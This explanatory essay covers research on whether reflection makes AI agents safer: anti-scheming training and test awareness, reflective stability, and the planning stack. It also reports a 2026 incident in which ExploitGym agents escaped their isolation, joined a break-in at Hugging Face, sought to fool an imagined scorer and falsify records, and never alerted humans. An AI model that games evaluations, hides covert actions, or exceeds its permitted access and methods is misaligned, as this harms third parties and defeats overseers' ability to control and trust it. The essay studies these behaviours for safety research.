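A study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for deception, did control what the models thought about. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) studied *covert actions*, such as secretly withholding or distorting information that matters to a task. They gave two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, written principles against such behaviour and trained them to reason about the principles before acting.

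They then tested the models in more than 180 environments that differed from those used in training. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3, and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. This large effect carried over to unfamiliar situations, as robustness requires. In the Go experiments, by contrast, training on one kind of ring gave limited protection against the next.

The researchers couldn't rule out that part of the improvement came from the models getting better at recognizing tests. The models often wrote in their chains of thought that someone might be testing them. The rate of covert actions fell when the researchers made the models more aware of this and rose when they made them less aware.

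Suppose, with invented figures, that a model acts covertly in 0.1% of cases when it suspects a test and in 3% when it doesn't, and that it suspects a test in 90% of the experiments. The measured rate would be

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 3% = 0.39%,

almost exactly what the researchers found for o3. If the same model never suspected a test in ordinary use, its rate there would be 3%, nearly eight times higher. That would still be a real improvement on 13%, but much less than the measurements suggest.

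Comparing the models before and after training also doesn't isolate the effect of reflection. The training taught the models the principles, gave them practice in following them, and made them reason about them, and any of the three might have lowered the rate. A cleaner test would train one group of models to follow the principles directly and another to reason about them first, using the same number of examples. It would then put both groups in situations that neither could recognize as a test. Building such situations gets harder as models get better at noticing small signs that a setting is artificial.

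## From 2024 to 2026: when reflection makes an agent less safe

Training a model to think about its rules before it acts helps only if the model still accepts those rules afterward. In *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024) described how an AI system's own reasoning might lead it to stop behaving well. They also argued that this could become more likely as systems get better at long projects.

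Lucassen and colleagues call a property of an AI system *reflectively stable* if the system would keep it when given the choice to modify itself. Engineers mostly don't aim for this. In the usual method, people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they like. The model becomes more helpful and better behaved, but the method doesn't address what it would want after thinking for a long time about its own goals. Lucassen and colleagues wanted to know whether this method is good enough for systems that will take over difficult work, such as alignment research itself.

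### A habit of stepping back

Their argument has four steps:

1. In a long task, an agent has to abandon strategies that aren't working. The paper's term for this is "stepping back".
2. Strategies fail in every kind of work and on every scale, so the agent will probably learn a general habit of stepping back.
3. A general habit applies to the agent's goals as well as to its methods.
4. If the agent's good behaviour would not survive a close look at its goals, the agent will eventually take that look, and the good behaviour will end.

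The paper pictures an agent's plans as a stack, in which each item is a way of achieving the one above it. For the diamond-making agent, the *planning stack* might look like this:

| Level | Item | Should the agent be free to abandon it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Do what the engineers ask and accept their corrections | No |
| 2 | Make real diamonds with this month's budget | Only if the engineers agree |
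| 3 | Squeeze graphite in a press | Yes |
| 4 | Get the broken press working | Yes |
| 5 | Order a new seal from the usual supplier | Yes |

If the supplier has no seals, the agent should drop level 5 and try another supplier. If it learns that presses of this type always break, it should return to level 2 and perhaps lease a mine instead. An agent that couldn't return to level 2 would spend the month calling suppliers.

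Lucassen and colleagues propose that an agent should step back whenever planning again from some level of the stack, with everything it now knows, would change what it does next. Stepping back sooner wastes time working out the same plan again, while waiting longer wastes time on a plan the agent would have dropped on reflection. They don't expect real agents to follow this rule exactly, since planning again from every level after every observation would be slow, but they expect more capable agents to come closer to it.

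The rule allows the agent to replan even at the top levels. Suppose training has given it a habit of obeying the engineers, but on reflection it would conclude that it cares more about glittering stones. The rule then requires it to plan again from the top, because doing so would change what it does next. If it hasn't done so yet, it obeys only because it plans slightly worse than it could, and making it a better planner would remove that reason for obeying.

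Turner's account of reflection suggests a reply. An agent that cares about obeying the engineers might refuse to pursue a line of thought because it predicts that doing so would end its obedience. But this only protects an agent that really cares about obedience and can foresee where the thought leads. An agent that obeys out of unexamined habit has no such reason to stop.

The fourth step is almost true by definition, since it concerns only good behaviour that wouldn't survive reflection. It doesn't establish whether the good behaviour of real systems is like that, but Lucassen thought it might be. He imagined giving GPT-4 a thousand cases in which helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty conflict, then making it work out a consistent set of values. He expected the result to depend on details of the rules of thumb it had learned, which aren't much like human ones, so its conclusions could surprise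 everyone. He also thought GPT-4 was barely capable enough for the example to make sense.

One reader who found the earlier steps convincing thought this part was weak. The reader expected an agent to explore the edge cases of its goals after its first attempts failed, but not to worry about conflicts among its values. In the diamond example, an agent whose press and mine have both failed might ask what else counts as a diamond, which would lead it to the lookalikes.

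### Three experiments

Lucassen and colleagues tested parts of the argument on OpenAI models that are now long outdated. In one experiment, they told GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 to solve quadratic equations by factoring first and to switch to the quadratic formula only if necessary. The researchers say they chose equations that factoring could not solve. They used GPT-4 to identify where each written solution switched methods, and this approach was right 98.5% of the time on a test set with known answers. They also interrupted each solution at regular intervals to ask the model whether it should change its approach. A model that followed the rule perfectly would answer yes only at the point where it switched.

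GPT-4's answers looked roughly like this, with a clear rise in "yes" answers just before the switch. GPT-3.5-turbo's looked almost like the opposite. But different wordings of the question gave quite different results, and all the wordings passed the researchers' checks, so the researchers picked one arbitrarily.

The paper prints two of the models' solutions, and the equations in both do factor. In one, GPT-3.5-turbo simplified the equation to x² − 16x + 39 = 0, found the correct answers, 13 and 3, and then recommended trying a different approach. If many of the equations were like this, the experiment partly measured how readily a model abandons a method that has already worked.

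A second experiment used a game with three levers whose random payouts averaged 50, 100 and 150. The models had to find the best lever and keep pulling it. None of the four models did this reliably, although simple learning programs can. GPT-3.5-turbo did worst, but the three versions of GPT-4 did not rank in a consistent order. When given no procedure for choosing, GPT-4 and GPT-4-turbo did better if they had to name a lever immediately than if they reasoned in writing first.

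The last experiment tested for circular preferences. Suppose an agent prefers card A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a penny to swap a card for one it prefers. Someone could take three pennies from it and leave it with the card it started with. The researchers took 50 random sets of six cards from the card game Dominion and asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 to choose between the cards in each pair. They then pointed out a circle in the model's choices and asked the model whether to remove it. GPT-4 had far fewer circles than GPT-3.5-turbo and always chose to remove them, under all six wordings of the question. GPT-3.5-turbo sometimes kept them.

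Lucassen and colleagues take this as a sign that more capable models are more likely to abandon an unstable preference once they examine it. However, preferring one Dominion card to another is a judgement about how to win, so it belongs near the bottom of the stack. A model that corrects such a judgement is pursuing the same goal more competently, and it might not treat its commitment to obeying people the same way. The researchers were also unsure whether GPT-4's greater consistency meant that it was approaching a stable set of preferences that still lets people correct it, or that it was losing the inconsistencies that made it correctable. They call all their results very preliminary, and they base the trend mainly on a comparison of two models.

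### Humans as a counterexample

Lucassen also had doubts about the argument itself. It works only if all four steps are right, and if each independently had an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all four were right would be about 41%. He also distrusted arguments that an AI system must have some human-like way of thinking to be capable.

His most interesting doubt was about people. They easily reconsider what they are doing in small matters, such as giving up on one approach to a proof or feeling for a light switch on the other side of the door. They are much worse at reconsidering their major life plans, and can spend years on something without asking whether it is still worth doing, yet they still do difficult research. If AI systems had the same imbalance, they might do a great deal of useful work without ever questioning the goals their designers gave them.

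A commenter had experienced the imbalance personally. They kept working towards a neuroscience degree for a couple of years after a proper look would have shown that it was useless for their goals. But the commenter thought that people seldom question their life plans because those plans seldom fail outright, while an AI system working on unsolved problems would fail completely and often. Lucassen agreed that this weakened the comparison. He had been about to reply that his own failures in alignment research had never made him question whether to do it, but then realized that they had.

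Some simple arithmetic shows how much the difficulty of the work could matter. Suppose the diamond-making agent starts to doubt an item in its stack once three ways of carrying it out have failed. It then doubts level 4 after three failed attempts at level 5, level 3 after nine, and level 2, the engineers' task, after 27 failures in a row. If each attempt independently fails with probability f, the chance that the first 27 all fail is f²⁷:

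| Chance that an attempt fails | Chance that the agent comes to doubt its task |
|---|---|
| 50% | about 1 in 134 million |
| 90% | about 6% |
| 100% | certain |

This agent would look dependable on ordinary work, so engineers who tested it only on such work would have no warning of what it might do with an impossible problem.

### Keeping reflection below a certain level

Jeremy Gillen, an alignment researcher, argues in *Context-dependent consequentialism* that a capable agent's goals will not stay confined to the settings in which it learned them. The piece is a written dialogue with another researcher, Matt, which they published unfinished. They imagine an AI system that can carry out a six-month research project. The system runs short of computing power and knows how to get more by breaking into a server.

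Matt thought the system might know this and still never consider doing it. Training could have taught it to combine ordinary research methods in new ways without teaching it to search everything it knows for a means to its goal. Gillen replied that research largely consists of noticing what is missing and finding ways to get it. He claimed that any truly original project would have more than ten parts further from the system's training than taking the computing power. Matt could not refute this, but he thought they needed a better way to measure "further".

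They also considered a system trained to favour one scientist's research style. Matt expected the style to limit which ideas the system thought of, without becoming one of its goals. Gillen expected the system to notice after six months that it rarely had certain kinds of ideas, and to correct this by practising other people's methods. The system could undo a trained restraint in the same way. If it never considers breaking into servers, it might classify this as a blind spot when it carefully reviews its own thinking. Johnson and colleagues want a wise AI system to look for gaps in its training. They recommend this skill for safety, but it could also lead the system to remove a safeguard.

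Near the end of *Context-dependent consequentialism*, Gillen suggests Matt might say that engineers could train a system not to reflect even when reflecting would obviously be useful, giving up a little capability for a lot of safety. A commenter similarly hoped that an agent could reflect enough to do useful work but not enough to overturn its goals, and gave the example of an accountant who works for the Nazis for decades and thinks only about accounting.

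Gillen doubted that the sweet spot exists. He asked for an example of a task on which an AI system would be much more useful than people without ever needing to fail and rethink its high-level strategy. The accountant is also an odd model of safety, because everyone except his employers would have been better off if he had reflected. His employers could rely on him because he didn't. Limiting an agent's reflection preserves its current goals, so it makes the agent safer only if those goals are better than the ones it would reach by reflecting.

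The commenter accepted that the example was weak but defended the general idea. The agent could still fail and rethink, as long as its rethinking never went above a certain level of the stack. Game-playing programs already work like this. KataGo's search constantly abandons unpromising sequences of moves but never reconsiders whether to win, because its programmers built it that way. Training might produce something similar in a language model. Engineers could measure how long an agent takes to notice a mistake at each level, then train it to notice mistakes quickly only at the lower levels. An agent trained this way would sometimes stay stuck for a long time because of an early mistake, and the engineers would have to restart it.

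Gillen agreed that such a limit was possible but thought engineers would need to understand the system's internal workings in depth to create it. He did not trust ordinary training to produce it, because the limit would have to hold through six months of work on an impossible problem while getting in the way of a solution. Lucassen had noticed a related danger, which is that an agent that puts more and more effort into getting around the limit will end up either succeeding or becoming useless for anything else.

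It may also be hard to decide which level the limit belongs to. The engineers may regard "use only the methods we allow" as part of level 1, while the agent may treat it as a detail of level 3 and drop it along with a method that fails.

### The break-in of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI gave a large number of AI agents a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. Each agent had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a program by using one specified weakness. The test's developers estimate that this is impossible for about 30 to 40% of the programs, which they did not intend. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them then took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

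Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the messages and the agents' written reasoning for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. They concluded that the agents seemed more interested in understanding how the test was scored than in stealing the answers. They used an AI model to read the transcripts of the 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and label their motives. By its labels, 97 showed an interest in the scorer. About 60 were mainly interested in the scorer, and roughly 30 were mainly interested in solutions or records of earlier attempts.

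Within hours of setting up their main message board, the agents worked out how to produce the hidden data without using the specified weakness. But they had read the paper about ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had not included this check, so the agents could have handed in their answers and passed. Instead, they spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer they had imagined, including ways to falsify the record of what they had done.

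Turner's defender had predicted in 2022 that a grader-optimizer would study its evaluator to exploit it, and these agents did something very similar. They also reflected on their own position, considering how their past actions would look to the scorer and whether they still had a chance of passing worth protecting. Several agents that thought their records had already ruined their chances volunteered for risky experiments that might help the rest. One concluded, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

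That willingness to help others doesn't fit the simple view that each agent wanted a high score. Twenty-one of the 100 gave helping their peers or the group as a reason for joining. An agent might want the whole group to pass, or it might just have learned to cooperate. One researcher pointed out that OpenAI had trained the agents to work with other agents in some cases.

The agents also understood what the engineers wanted. They often wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One judged the activity malicious and refused to take part. Another asked the group whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, and dropped the idea when a third agent objected that this would be manipulating a real person. But Wijk and colleagues found that such doubts rarely changed what the agents did. One agent noted that the attack was out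 of scope but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and no agent alerted anyone.

When the permitted method failed, the agents moved back up the planning stack to the goal of passing the test and dropped the rule about methods. Lucassen and colleagues describe a different outcome, in which an agent examines its highest goal and replaces it. Most of these agents seem never to have questioned whether passing was worth the trouble. If passing was their highest goal, a limit that kept them from rethinking it would not have prevented the break-in, because they rethought only what was below it in the stack.

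### What the investigation could not establish about motives

The figures on motives are less reliable than they look because Wijk and colleagues had no time to check GPT-5.6 Sol's labels carefully. They had to leave much of the reading to the model because there were about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long. It made mistakes that they thought a careful human would have avoided, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. GPT-5.6 Sol also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. The rest were copies of an internal research model that the investigators had no chance to question or test.

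Even perfect labels would describe only what the agents wrote. Byrd's warning applies to motives too, since a written reason may not be the one that produced the action.

It is also hard to tell whether these agents wanted a high score for its own sake or a real solution, because many of them had impossible tasks and no honest way to succeed. In the first hours, most of the messages were about finding valid solutions, and attempts to fool the scorer took over later. That could mean that the agents preferred honest success and gave up on it, or that they wanted a pass all along and tried the most obvious way first. A better test would offer a difficult but solvable task and an easy way to cheat, since the two kinds of agent behave differently when both are available. It would also tell some of the agents that nobody was going to score them.

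The incident had no comparison group of less reflective agents either. Such agents might have kept trying the permitted method until their budgets ran out, or they might have joined the attack without the hesitation that stopped a few of the agents in the incident.

The investigation did not cover how training produced the behaviour. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a full inquiry should examine whether particular training runs reinforced it, and accepts that this could take weeks or months. If training had rewarded the agents for passing tests by any means, they already had a bad goal and reflection helped them pursue it. If training had given them a real commitment to the rules, and that commitment gave way after days of failure, their reflection did the kind of damage Lucassen worried about.
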